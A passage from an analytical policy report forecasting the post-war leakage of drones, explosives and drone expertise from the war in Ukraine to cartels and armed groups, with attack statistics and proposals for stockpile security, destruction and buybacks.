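| Ukraine investigated cartel-linked recruits | Fair: press reports that lead back to one newsletter |
| Such recruits completed FPV training | Weak: an allegation under investigation |
| They went home and trained others | No public evidence |
| They caused the growth in cartel drone attacks in Mexico | Unlikely |

The last claim is unlikely because Mexican cartels were already using drones heavily in 2021, before the International Legion existed. Recruits from Ukraine might have made later attacks more skilful, but nobody has shown this.

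The story is still plausible. The Legion needed volunteers and could not easily check a recruit's past in Mexico or Colombia. For someone whose employer already has drones and explosives, a few months in Ukraine would be an efficient way to learn to use them. The story justifies forecasting a handful of such cases, but not hundreds.

Reintegration programmes would not have stopped these men, since they never meant to become civilians. Better screening of recruits or limits on which foreigners can enter advanced drone courses might have stopped them. Both measures would have to be in place during the war.

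### From 100,000 trained people to a number of instructors

Neither army publishes how many drone specialists it has, but we can make a rough estimate for Ukraine. Its drone units flew 449,000 missions in July 2026. If each crew flew 50 missions a month, that would take about 9,000 crews. At three to six people per crew, that is 27,000 to 54,000 people. Adding people who have rotated out, workshop staff, instructors and company engineers could bring the total to about 100,000. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, and Russia may have at least as many.

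The next step is the share who will sell lessons to criminals or armed groups. Colombia's overall reoffending rate of 20 percent is a starting point, but it covers every kind of crime. Suppose that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 of those who turn to crime do so by teaching drone skills. The calculation is then:

instructors = trained people × share who turn to crime × share of those who teach

For 100,000 people, the low case is 100,000 × 20% × 0.5% = 100 instructors, or 0.1% of the total. The high case is 100,000 × 20% × 5% = 1,000, or 1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share who teach, which is a guess.

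The UNIDIR survey gives a second way to make the estimate. Half of the Colombians surveyed had received an invitation, but they live near active armed groups and most Ukrainians don't. If buyers approach 2 percent of drone specialists, 28 percent of those are tempted and half of the tempted accept, then 0.28 percent would accept, or 280 per 100,000. This also relies on guesses, so its agreement with the first method is only mildly reassuring. A working figure of 300 per 100,000 seems fair if Ukraine reaches a peace agreement and its veterans' programme functions. After a Russian victory, with units dispersing and companies closing, 1,000 would be more realistic.

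Knowledge of jamming and of the newest drones goes out of date quickly, while former fighters return to crime gradually, so fewer of them would pass that knowledge on while it was current. Only 7.3 percent of the Colombians in the Cambridge thesis had reoffended after two years. At that rate instead of 20 percent, 37 to 365 people per 100,000 would start teaching while their knowledge was fresh. Basic flying skills last longer, and a gang attacking undefended targets may need nothing more.

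A few hundred instructors could still train a lot of pilots. If each taught ten people a year, 100 instructors would train 1,000 pilots a year, and 1,000 would train 10,000. Their students would need drones and explosives before they could do much harm, so these figures are upper limits on the number of new attackers.

The number of groups that gain the skill matters more than the number of lessons, because a group with one good instructor can then train its own people. Suppose 50 groups want an instructor and each instructor works for one of them, chosen at random. The expected share of groups that get at least one is 1 − (49/50)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of instructors.

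| Instructors | Groups that get at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% |

Cutting the number of instructors from 1,000 to 100 would therefore barely reduce how many groups learn, although each group would have fewer teachers. A further cut to 10 would greatly reduce the number of groups that learn.

Real instructors will not spread out at random. If they follow their old commanders, as the Colombian evidence suggests, several may end up with the same client. Fewer groups would then gain drone skills, but each might get a complete team of a pilot, an engineer and someone who knows how to plan an attack.

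### What would lower the number

A general jobs programme would probably have a modest effect. If it cut the number of instructors by a fifth, as the Liberian programme cut illicit work, there would be 240 instead of 300. That reduction would be worthwhile, but most groups that wanted an instructor could still find one.

Payments that continue for several years, and that stop if a veteran commits a crime, should do better. A paid reserve would suit Ukraine, which will want its specialists back if Russia attacks again. Paying 10,000 of the most skilled people $500 a month for two years would cost $120 million. If those 10,000 included everyone who would otherwise have taught, and the payments stopped a fifth of those would-be instructors, Ukraine would keep 60 people from teaching at $2 million each. That is hard to justify for this purpose alone, but much easier if the army needs the reserve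 anyway.

A reserve also keeps soldiers in touch with their commanders, which seems dangerous given the Colombian findings. But Daly and colleagues warned that trying to dissolve the FARC's networks might drive its members back to arms, and they recommended giving commanders legal positions so that their followers would come with them. The same approach suits drone units, because a respected commander who starts a legal company or runs a training school can offer work to the people most likely to receive other offers.

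Officials could therefore start by contacting a short list of commanders and senior engineers before their units disband or their companies run out of orders. These people would often be the first to hear that a foreign buyer was looking for pilots. Veterans who receive a threat or an unwanted offer also need somewhere to report it without risking their benefits, since fear was the most common reason people in the UNIDIR survey gave for going back.

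Special payments can cause resentment. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, villages in a programme for conflict victims became less accepting of former fighters, and Morel and Lulseged say that disputes over who received the money may be one reason. Ukrainians have a higher opinion of their soldiers than many villagers had of returning rebels, but infantry veterans who are struggling to find work may still object if the state pays drone pilots extra to keep them from working for criminals. Calling the payment a reserve salary would be accurate and easier to defend.

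None of these measures would reach foreign volunteers who have gone home, and Western governments can do little about Russian specialists directly. They can offer visas and legal jobs to engineers who leave Russia, although some of those engineers might be spies. They will have to find the rest by watching for instructors where the buyers are. A government that finds an instructor late can stop further lessons, but it can't take back the skills already taught the way it can buy back weapons.

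## Asking what leakage adds to what armed groups can already buy

If a gang attacks a rival with a stolen FPV drone but would otherwise have bought one and made the same attack, the theft caused no added harm. A forecaster needs to know what groups already do with drones and parts from ordinary shops. They already do a great deal, and the number of attacks has grown quickly with no known supply from Ukraine's depots. Leaks of complete small drones would probably add little, but leaks of military warheads and long-range drones could add a lot.

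### What groups do with commercial drones

The Islamic State was the first group to arm commercial drones on a large scale. It was using them to scout targets by 2014, and in 2016 it began fitting them with explosives in Iraq and Syria. It bought drones and parts through legitimate businesses that served as fronts, and a central committee standardised the munitions.

Mexican authorities seized one of the country's first known armed drones during a traffic stop in October 2017, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. The table below gives the defence ministry's counts of drone attacks up to mid-2023. *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (Sainz, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks between 2020 and 2026, but this total cannot extend that series because it combines ministry records with data from consultancies and from ACLED, which tracks political violence worldwide. The total is probably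 a minimum drawn from incomplete records, since the ministry had already counted 605 attacks by mid-2023 and a total of exactly 1,000 would mean that attacks had since slowed to about 120 a year.

NCITE, a research centre funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, produced a much lower count. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) reports that NCITE found 221 incidents in ACLED's data for Mexico from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people. Sainz mistakenly describes all 221 as lethal. ACLED depends heavily on published reports, so it probably misses many attacks on remote villages.

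Colombia's armed groups started using drones later but now attack with them more than once a day. The first recorded attacks were in 2018, and the first person killed was a 10-year-old boy, in July 2024. The Guardian gives both ACLED's and the defence ministry's counts for 2024 and 2025. ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) cites the Fundación Ideas para la Paz, which found that attacks in the first nine months of 2026 were up 95 percent on the same period of 2025. Periódico Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) puts the year's total at 358 by November.

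| Place and period | Attacks | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2020 | 5 | Defence ministry |
| Mexico, 2021 | 107 | Defence ministry |
| Mexico, 2022 | 233 | Defence ministry |
| Mexico, first half of 2023 | 260 | Defence ministry |
| Mexico, 2021–25 | 221 | NCITE, from ACLED's data |
| Colombia, 2024 | 38 or 61 | ACLED or defence ministry |
| Colombia, 2025 | 149 or 333 | ACLED or defence ministry |
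| Colombia, January–September 2026 | 323 | Fundación Ideas para la Paz |

Combining figures from different rows into one trend can be badly misleading. Comparing ACLED's 38 attacks in 2024 with the Colombian ministry's 333 in 2025 would suggest a ninefold rise. ACLED's own figures give a fourfold rise, and the ministry's give about a 5.5-fold rise.

The numbers are smaller elsewhere in Latin America. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes a drone dropping a bomb on security forces during an October 2025 raid on the Comando Vermelho gang in Rio de Janeiro. Gangs had been using drones to fly contraband into prisons, mainly in Brazil, since about 2014. R. Evan Ellis, who studies the region's security, describes a September 2024 attack on a maximum-security prison in Ecuador with a drone carrying 40 pounds of explosives. In Haiti, the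 government has made most of the known drone attacks. CSIS reports that government drones allegedly caused 80 casualties in one day of operations against gangs, which have also used some drones.

In the Sahel, the main armed group using drones is the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM. ACLED has documented at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023, according to Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100, but that figure covers the whole Sahel and all "drone violence", which may be a broader category. Across Africa, insurgents made nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, according to ADF Magazine.

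ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) has the most useful worldwide figure for a forecast. It counts 469 non-state groups that attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. If about 58 new groups a year start using armed drones while the war in Ukraine continues, the same number in the year after a ceasefire would not be a sign of leakage.

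### How much of the rise came from Ukraine

The rise in Mexico began before Russia's full-scale invasion, and well before the reports of cartel recruits training in Ukraine, so the war can't have started it. But the war may have contributed to later growth in the region. Amaya reports that ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, more than 72 percent of them between January 2025 and August 2026. The methods have also started to look more Ukrainian. Mexican cartels had mostly dropped explosives from hovering quadcopters, but in April 2025 a video appeared to show the Jalisco New Generation Cartel's first attack with an FPV drone, which failed. According to Small Wars Journal, the cartel has since experimented with fibre-optic control, which became common in Ukraine only in 2025.

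Cartels can learn what works from combat videos and order the parts online, so they don't need leaked weapons. A forecaster should count this imitation as something that would happen even without leakage, because guarding Ukraine's depots won't prevent it.

### Places where a drone war has stopped

There is no well-documented public case of a drone from the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh or Tigray reaching criminals or armed groups elsewhere, though some cases would be expected if military drones usually spread after a war. Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions to defeat Armenian forces in 2020. Ethiopia's government used imported drones against Tigrayan forces until the peace agreement of November 2022.

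This is only weak evidence about Ukraine, because neither war left behind hundreds of thousands of drones that one person can carry. Both governments survived and kept control of their drones, which were few, expensive and hard to operate without a trained crew and a ground station. Ethiopia soon used its drones again, against rebels in the Amhara region.

Syria is a closer match because the rebels used small drones and the old government collapsed. The Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, had its own drone unit. The Washington Post reported that month that Ukrainian military intelligence had sent the group about 20 operators and 150 FPV drones. If that is right, it is the best-known case of drones from the war in Ukraine reaching an armed group elsewhere, and a government sent them on purpose. The group's leaders then took over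 the state, so much of its arsenal presumably became government property. ACLED still lists Syria among at least 17 countries where non-state groups used drones in 2025, but its count doesn't show where those drones came from.

The Islamic State lost its last Syrian territory in March 2019, and its affiliates in Africa were using drones within a few years. These affiliates appear to have bought commercial drones and copied methods from the group's propaganda, rather than received old ones from Iraq or Syria.

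In these cases, know-how and state supply have mattered more than leftover machines. But no war fought with millions of FPV drones has ended yet, so the lack of leaked drones should lower a forecast only a little.

### Theories of how weapons spread

Scholars disagree about what stops armed groups from adopting new weapons, and each answer has different implications for leakage.

Audrey Kurth Cronin compares drones with dynamite and the Kalashnikov in *Power to the People* (2020). She argues that violent groups take up "open" technologies, which are cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and on sale to civilians. If she is right, armed drones should spread widely through ordinary trade, and leftovers from a war should make little difference. The 469 groups fit this prediction well, but the theory is worse at explaining where attacks happen. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *How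 Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa, although people can buy a quadcopter almost anywhere.

One reason may be that buying a weapon is easier than organising people to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or forces an organisation to change how it works. He thinks old organisations with settled habits find such changes especially hard. Small drones cost little, so his theory implies that how well a group uses them will depend on its organisation. The Islamic State had its central committee, for example, and the Jalisco cartel has a dedicated drone unit with its own insignia. In Colombia, the National Liberation Army (ELN), a rebel group founded in the 1960s, took up drones late, as Horowitz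 would expect. But by 2025 almost all of the country's major armed groups were believed to be using them, which is faster than his theory suggests for old organisations.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli were more sceptical that drones would spread. They argued that few countries had the industry, trained staff and communications networks to build and use larger military drones. This has held up fairly well for long-range drones. The Houthis in Yemen have them, for example, but with Iranian help. Makers of small drones avoid the problem by relying on the consumer electronics industry. CSIS still describes the lack of a manufacturing base as a key weakness of Latin American criminal groups. That may be changing. In November 2026, Colombian police seized three 3D printers in the city of Pasto that a rebel faction had allegedly used to make frames and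 propellers, though the printers could not have made motors or chips.

Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, who have studied non-state groups directly, predicted in *Off the Shelf* (2020) that such groups would mostly use commercial drones for small tactical attacks. Nearly all the Latin American record fits that prediction. In *Emulating Underdogs* (2023), they argued that Russia and Ukraine were copying non-state groups when they sent commercial drones to the front. Since then, non-state groups have also copied Russia and Ukraine, as the fibre-optic experiments in Mexico show.

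All four accounts suggest that leaked quadcopters would change little. They differ more on complex weapons. Gilli and Gilli's argument implies that a leaked long-range drone would give a group a weapon it could neither build nor replace, so the extra harm would come in a short burst unless a government kept supplying more drones.

### An exercise with Ukrainian pilots

In *Crime by Drone*, a report for the Global Initiative, Ginn and Goodwin (2025) asked serving Ukrainian drone pilots how criminals might use lessons from the war. The pilots worked through hypothetical cases of arms smuggling and assassination, and also answered questions about land and sea drones.

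They thought criminals could fly grenades across a border but would not make money from it. They thought criminals were extremely unlikely to fly rifles across because of the risk of capture. Smuggling tobacco or drugs would pay better. An assassination by drone would require days of surveillance and a fairly large team, so hiring a gunman could be cheaper. The exceptions were targets that a gunman could not reach and killings meant to show off a gang's power.

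Ginn and Goodwin conclude that criminals will probably use drones mainly for smuggling and surveillance. They also conclude that the main limit on criminals is a shortage of skilled pilots, engineers and organisers, since parts are on open sale.

Evidence from the US–Mexico border supports the conclusion about smuggling and surveillance. Latin Times' *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels* reports that a US official told the Senate that cartel drones made more than 27,000 flights within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024. That is about 100 times the 260 attacks Mexico counted in the first half of 2023. The ratio may be too high, because observers can mistake a hobbyist's drone for a cartel's. The head of US Northern Command gave a lower figure of more than 1,000 drone incursions a month, many of them probably harmless. Even if only 1,000 drones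 crossed each month and a quarter of them were criminal, there would be about six criminal flights for every attack.

The exercise is a better guide to Europe than to places where armed groups fight over territory. Its participants were soldiers who judged the smuggling cases by conditions on Ukraine's borders. Ginn and Goodwin note that smugglers do fly weapons from Egypt to Israel, where the terrain is different and some buyers are militants. In Colombia, most drone attacks hit police, army patrols and rival groups, none of which are hard to find. Groups may also move on to attacks as they gain experience. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes groups that began with intelligence gathering and later took up armed drones.

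If smuggling and surveillance remain the main uses, most leaked drones will be of limited interest to criminals. An FPV drone has a short flight time and needs constant skilled control, while a shop-bought camera drone can hover and return to its launch point by itself.

### Calculating the added harm

A rough calculation shows why the type of weapon matters so much. The 221 Mexican incidents killed 77 people, an average of 0.35 per incident. Suppose groups make 1,000 attacks with leaked FPV drones and home-made explosives, and that without the leak they would have made 900 similar attacks with drones they bought.

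added deaths = 1,000 × 0.35 − 900 × 0.35 = 35

The leaked drones would kill 350 people, but only a tenth of those deaths would be added harm. Now suppose the drones leak with military warheads that double the number of deaths per attack:

added deaths = 1,000 × 0.70 − 900 × 0.35 = 385

The number of leaked drones is the same, but the added harm is 11 times greater. The rate of 0.35 is probably too high, because journalists are more likely to report attacks that kill someone. A lower rate would reduce both results but leave the factor of 11 unchanged.

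The assumption that groups would have made 900 of the 1,000 attacks anyway depends on whether a shortage of drones limits their attacks. In Colombia it evidently doesn't. If each of the 333 attacks in 2025 used up five drones at $400 each, the drones would have cost less than $700,000, a small sum for groups funded by cocaine and illegal gold. When legal imports became harder, the groups started making their own drones. Camilo Mendoza, a retired Colombian air force major, told the Associated Press that this was "much cheaper and more effective".

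Leaks could matter more to a poor group, or to one in a country where police watch drone sales. A stolen shipment also provides hundreds of identical drones at once, which would be useful for a mass attack and hard to buy unnoticed. For those groups, perhaps half of the attacks with leaked drones would not have happened without the leak. For most others, free drones would mainly save money. If the state survives and guarded stores lose 6,000 to 18,000 FPV drones in the first year, as estimated earlier from the small-arms record, groups would save at most about $7 million in total.

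Leaked items are likely to add most where they cost much more than in Ukraine. FPV drone parts cost about the same everywhere, so leaked ones would probably add little. But according to Ginn and Goodwin, a grenade costs $10 to $30 where supplies are good and €135 to €450 in Sweden, so leaked explosives would probably add a lot in northern Europe.

Leaked explosives would add less in Mexico, where cartels already make their own. Fortune (2026) reports that authorities deactivated nearly 3,200 explosive devices in the state of Michoacán in 2024. The cartels could still kill with explosives if they had no drones, because they also bury bombs under roads. One of these bombs killed eight soldiers in Michoacán in 2025.

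### Which items would add most

The table gives a range for the added share, the part of the harm done with a leaked item that would not have happened without the leak. In the calculation above, it was 10 percent for drones without military warheads and 55 percent for drones with them. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence in this section and the last two, and they apply to an armed group without a government sponsor.

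| Leaked item | What the group could use instead | Added share |
|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopters | The same models from a shop | Under 5% |
| FPV drones without warheads | Parts or kits for a few hundred dollars | 5–20% |
| Tested guidance software | Commercial tracking software, open-weight models or a better pilot | 10–40% |
| Jam-resistant links | Some commercial equipment, with trial and error | 20–50% |
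| Military warheads | Home-made explosives or stolen grenades | 40–80% |
| Long-range attack drones | Little that matches them | 70–95% |

**Long-range drones** are at the bottom of the table because no shop sells a substitute with a similar range and warhead. In Sudan, where both sides of the civil war have military drones, drone attacks killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That is about 35 times the number NCITE found in Mexico over five years. The comparison is imperfect because Sudan is in a full-scale war and the army's drones caused many of the deaths. Long-range drones are bulky and few in number, so fewer should leak.

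Warheads are the bigger worry for criminal use because there are far more of them and they are easy to hide. Factory-made explosives are usually more reliable and powerful than improvised ones. The share of leaked warheads that adds to what criminals could already get should be near 40 percent in Mexico and near 80 percent in most of Europe.

**Jam-resistant links** only help against an opponent who jams. Until recently few victims of gangs could jam drones, but that is starting to change. CSIS describes a photograph of a Sinaloa Cartel member with a jammer that retails for about $100,000, and Colombia has bought $25 million of American anti-drone equipment for its bases. As these defences spread, links and guidance that already work under jamming in Ukraine will become more valuable.

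**Guidance software** is fairly easy to replace with something built or downloaded, but a group won't know how well its version works until it fails in an attack. Leaked military software would save that trial and error. The share that leakage adds should be near 40 percent for rebels fighting an army and near 10 percent for most gangs.

The ranges would be much lower for a group with a sponsor. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, get their drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED. In Somalia, the jihadist group al-Shabaab is developing its drones with help from the Houthis, ADF Magazine reports. Leaked long-range drones would add to those the Rapid Support Forces already have, but they might be the first for a rebel group without a sponsor.

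## Securing, destroying and buying back stocks

As a ceasefire approaches, officials should count the weapons, move the most dangerous parts into guarded stores, decide what to keep, destroy the rest, and only then buy back what has already leaked. An army has to know which drones it owns before it can decide which to scrap. If the state starts buying drones from the public before it secures its own, soldiers can steal from the stores and sell the drones back to it. For FPV drones, the most useful step is probably to store the warheads apart from the airframes, which costs little and could prevent most of the added harm.

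### Recording before the ceasefire

The United States has made the best-documented attempt to track weapons in this war. It applies "enhanced end-use monitoring" to 21 sensitive types of weapon, which requires checking each item's serial number soon after delivery and then every year. Ukraine has received eight of these types, including Javelin and Stinger missiles, night-vision devices and the Switchblade, a small attack drone.

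The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that in June 2023 these checks were overdue for weapons worth $1.005 billion, or 59 percent of the total value. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024) reports that the share had been higher in February. The Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that it fell sharply over the next year.

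| Date | Share of tracked weapons overdue for a check |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | 87% |
| June 2023 | 60% |
| May 2024 | 12% |

The database flags a weapon as overdue if nobody checks it within 90 days of its entering the records, or if more than 365 days pass between checks. The first audit did not assess whether anyone had diverted weapons, which was beyond its scope. According to the audit, the backlog arose partly because there were too few inspectors, they could not move freely in Ukraine, and there was no procedure for wartime checks until December 2022.

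Many of the overdue weapons had probably been fired. Two-thirds of the weapons on the overdue list in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and 91 percent of that group had never been checked. More than half of the unchecked items were expendable weapons such as Javelins and Stingers. At first, Ukrainian forces did not record missile launches by serial number, so a Javelin that had been fired could stay on the list for two years. Ukraine had also made the opposite error, listing 421 items as lost, destroyed or used that later turned up in its own stores.

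The fall to 12 percent mainly reflects better paperwork. Ukrainian forces began sending quarterly inventories, and American officials removed fired and destroyed weapons from the overdue list. Neither audit measured theft, so the fall is not evidence that theft declined. Because of the war, the first audit did not assess the security of Ukraine's storage sites. In 2024, the database still had no inventory data for 30 percent of the weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine.

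By June 2026 the US military had still found no credible evidence of illicit diversion, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American aid to Ukraine. This is reassuring about theft, but the American definition of illicit diversion excludes weapons that Russian troops capture.

None of this monitoring covers cheap drones. A Switchblade 300 costs about $78,000, as much as 220 FPV drones. It would still be practical to check every FPV drone once. At five minutes each, checking a stock of 600,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 people working for a year. But 600,000 new drones arrive every month, and checking them all would take about 350 people working full time.

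Sampling would be cheaper. The army could seal the drones in numbered boxes, count the boxes and open a few at random. If 1 percent of the boxes have something missing, the chance that a check of 300 finds at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The first count of drone stocks should come before the ceasefire. If it comes three months into the peace, a storekeeper can sell drones in the meantime and record them as flown in the last week of the war. Units also need a way to add unrecorded drones to the books without punishment, or they will hide those drones from the inspectors.

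A backlog that stays high for months is the obvious sign of failure. An inspector should also worry about a unit that never reports a discrepancy, because an honest count of thousands of drones nearly always contains mistakes.

### Gathering weapons into guarded stores

Accidents are a strong reason to improve storage. The Small Arms Survey has recorded more than 600 unplanned explosions at munitions sites in about 100 countries since 1979. In Cyprus in 2011, 98 containers of confiscated munitions blew up after more than two years in the open, killing 13 people and disabling the island's largest power station. In 2017, fires and explosions destroyed much of two large depots in Ukraine, at Balakliia and Kalynivka, and officials suspected sabotage.

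Damaged lithium batteries can catch fire, so storing drones fully assembled and armed puts a likely source of fire beside explosives. Keeping batteries, airframes and warheads in separate buildings makes accidents less likely and forces a thief to break into more than one building to get a working armed drone.

Storing warheads separately from airframes also makes guarding cheaper. Suppose a secure site needs 20 guards at $10,000 a year each. Guarding 1,000 sites that hold complete drones would cost $200 million a year, about the value of 600,000 FPV drones. If the army moved the warheads to 50 secure stores and left the airframes in ordinary locked warehouses, the guards would cost $10 million a year. Using only five stores would save more, but a single explosion or Russian strike could then destroy a fifth of the warheads.

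Participants in GI-TOC's exercise on how the war might end discussed letting civilians store their guns in police stations or community arsenals. They concluded that people who distrust the state might not use these stores, and that thieves might target them.

There is much less evidence that better storage reduces theft. Assistance programmes tend to publish how many doors they have fitted and guards they have trained, but these figures don't show how many weapons disappeared before and after the work. States that survive wars lose few weapons, which suggests that guarded depots work, but their functioning police and courts could also explain the low losses. Planners should therefore treat any precise estimate of the benefit as a guess.

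If security at a storage site is failing, sealed crates from a single production batch may start to appear on the black market. A fire at the site just before an inspection also deserves an investigation, since it could destroy evidence of theft.

### Deciding what to keep

An army that fears another invasion will want to keep all its weapons. But an FPV drone loses half its value against a modern opponent every nine months, so one that cost $350 is worth about $140 to the army after a year and less than $90 after 18 months, though it stays dangerous to civilians for longer.

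One solution is for the purchase contract to set an expiry date for every batch of drones, perhaps 18 months after delivery. When the date arrives, the army must upgrade the drones, use them for training or scrap them. This spares a defence minister from having to order the destruction of working weapons in a tense first year of peace. Training is an especially cheap way to dispose of old airframes, because student pilots crash many of them.

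The bigger decision is whether to cancel orders for drones that factories have not yet built. Three months of deliveries after a ceasefire could add 1.8 million FPV drones and cost about $630 million. If manufacturers agreed to cancel for half the price, the state would save $315 million and have no extra drones to guard. The saving would be smaller if most firms had already bought the parts.

Cancelling drone orders could bankrupt a manufacturer, which may then sell its unused stock to anyone. The state could make the cancellation payment conditional on an inspection of the factory's finished drones, rejected batches and guidance modules. It could also pay firms to upgrade drones already in the reserve, which would keep engineers employed without increasing the stock.

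If a reserve grows every year, or a unit doesn't know how old its drones are, that is a sign that nobody is really deciding which weapons to keep.

### Destroying the surplus

The largest precedent is again the destruction of shoulder-fired missiles (MANPADS). By 2011 the US State Department had helped more than 30 countries destroy over 32,500 of them, nearly three times the highest estimate of the number missing in Libya. A destroyed missile can't be stolen or sold, so the programme certainly removed some risk. The number of attacks it prevented is harder to estimate, because the governments that agreed to take part may have been the ones least likely to lose their missiles, and attacks on airliners were already becoming rarer.

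Destroying weapons can also kill people. In March 2008 an explosion at a site in Gërdec, Albania, where workers were dismantling old ammunition, killed 26 people and injured about 300. Drone disposal should therefore start with the airframes, which a recycling firm can shred once someone has removed the batteries, and specialists should handle the warheads.

Disposing of the warheads should be fairly cheap. If 600,000 warheads weigh a kilogram each and disposal costs $2,000 a tonne, the total is $1.2 million. Warheads that volunteers made in workshops would cost more to dispose of, because nobody has reliable records of what is inside them. Even at ten times the price, disposal would cost only about $20 per drone. The loss of the drones' military value is larger, but that value shrinks every month.

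Officials can fake destruction by signing certificates for weapons they have sold. To prevent this, someone from outside the unit should choose the crates, record the serial numbers where there are any, and weigh the scrap. If a serial number on a destruction certificate later turns up on a seized weapon, the programme has failed at that site, and investigators can check who signed the certificate.

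### Recovering what is already out

Governments have tried three main ways of getting weapons back from the public, with very different results. They can pay for each weapon (a buyback), promise not to prosecute people who hand weapons in (an amnesty), or reward the whole community with something like a road or street lighting (a weapons-for-development scheme).

| Programme | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
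| Australia, 1996–97 | Compensation, together with a new ban | About 640,000 guns |
| Serbia, May 2023 | Amnesty after two mass shootings | About 13,500 items in the first week |
| Gramsh district, Albania, 1999 | Development projects | About 6,000 weapons |
| Kosovo, September 2003 | Development money for municipalities | 155 weapons |

Australia paid a little over A$300 million in compensation, or roughly A$475 a gun. It had advantages that Ukraine will lack, since it was at peace and most owners had bought their guns legally. The ban also meant that owners who refused the money could not legally use their guns.

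The development schemes in Albania and Kosovo made similar offers, but Kosovo's recovered less than 0.05 percent of the 330,000 to 460,000 guns that civilians were thought to have. Kosovo's political future was unsettled, and many people expected to need their guns again. Albanian villagers, by contrast, had less reason to keep their looted guns because they could no longer easily sell them abroad. Ukrainians who expect Russia to return may keep their weapons, as people in Kosovo did.

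Serbia's amnesty cost little and worked quickly, but it followed a national shock that no government can plan. The number of items handed in also doesn't measure their quality, because people may hand in an old, rusty rifle and keep their pistol.

### Ukraine's register and the 90-day window

The Unified Register of Weapons, one of two sets of weapons records Ukraine keeps, opened in June 2023 and covers legal civilian firearms. It started slowly, and by October 2024 it held about 750,000 of the country's 1.4 million legally owned weapons, according to Schroeder and colleagues. By 1 April 2026, people had officially registered 1.166 million weapons and items of special equipment (Kravchenko, 2026, *Over 1.16 million weapons have been registered in Ukraine*).

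Under a separate procedure, civilians have been able since 25 November 2024 to declare to the police any weapons they found during the war and keep them legally until martial law ends. They then have 90 days to hand the weapons in, have them deactivated or convert them to a type that civilians may own.

| Date | Firearms declared since November 2024 |
|---|---|
| After about one month | 2,000 |
| August 2025 | 11,209 |
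| August 2026 | 23,132 |
| October 2026 | over 24,700 |

The October figure comes from Ukrinform's *Українці задекларували понад 24,7 тисячі одиниць вогнепальної зброї*. Declarations have slowed from about 2,000 in the first month to roughly 1,000 a month over the past year. If Ukraine has 1 to 5 million illicit weapons, as officials have estimated, people have declared 0.5 to 2.5 percent of them. The true share could be higher, because officials have not explained how they reached those estimates.

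Very few people have given up their weapons. National Police figures from August 2026 show about 470 firearms handed in voluntarily, or one for every 49 declared. This is understandable during a war, so the most important period will be the 90 days after martial law ends. Police will at least know who has the declared weapons. Somebody who never declared a rifle will have less reason to come forward, because declarations are valid only if made under martial law, and illegal possession carries three to seven years in prison.

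The deadline may also help criminals. GI-TOC warns that owners who face a penalty for keeping a weapon but get no payment for returning it may sell it to a trafficker instead. Traffickers could then build up stocks cheaply while others disarm. A modest payment would compete with traffickers' offers, although participants in the exercise pointed out that criminals could also use a buyback to turn illicit guns into cash.

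The Ukrainian parliament's research service has examined a bill, introduced in June 2026, that would pay people cash for handing over weapons the armed forces critically need. This could help supply the army during the war. A peacetime scheme should choose its targets differently, because weapons the army doesn't need, such as old warheads, may still be very useful to a gang.

The declaration rules cover rifled firearms up to 12.7 mm, smooth-bore weapons up to 23 mm, and ammunition, but not drones. A farmer with a crashed FPV drone in his barn can call the police, but he has no equivalent right to declare it. Traffickers already have such weapons. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, reports that a joint operation against seven trafficking networks seized attack drones and more than 1,000 kilograms of explosives. Before martial law ends, Ukraine should let people declare drones and their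 warheads too, and send specialists to collect them so that nobody has to carry an explosive to a police station.

### The price problem

Buying back drones is harder than buying back missiles. The CIA could offer high prices for Stingers without encouraging Afghan commanders to make more, because they could not build them. But anyone with parts and some skill can build an FPV drone for about $350, so a buyback that pays more than that rewards people for making them.

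| Offer per drone | Profit on building a new one for $350 | What people are likely to bring |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$300 | Broken and outdated drones |
| $350 | None | Some working leftovers |
| $500 | $150 | New drones built for the buyback |

At $500 each, a budget of $10 million would buy 20,000 drones. If all of them were newly built to sell to the programme, the builders would make a $3 million profit and the number of leaked drones would not fall. A low offer avoids this but misses working drones, which matter most, because their owners can probably sell them for more elsewhere. Even a low offer could tempt a soldier to steal from a depot, since he would pay nothing for the drones.

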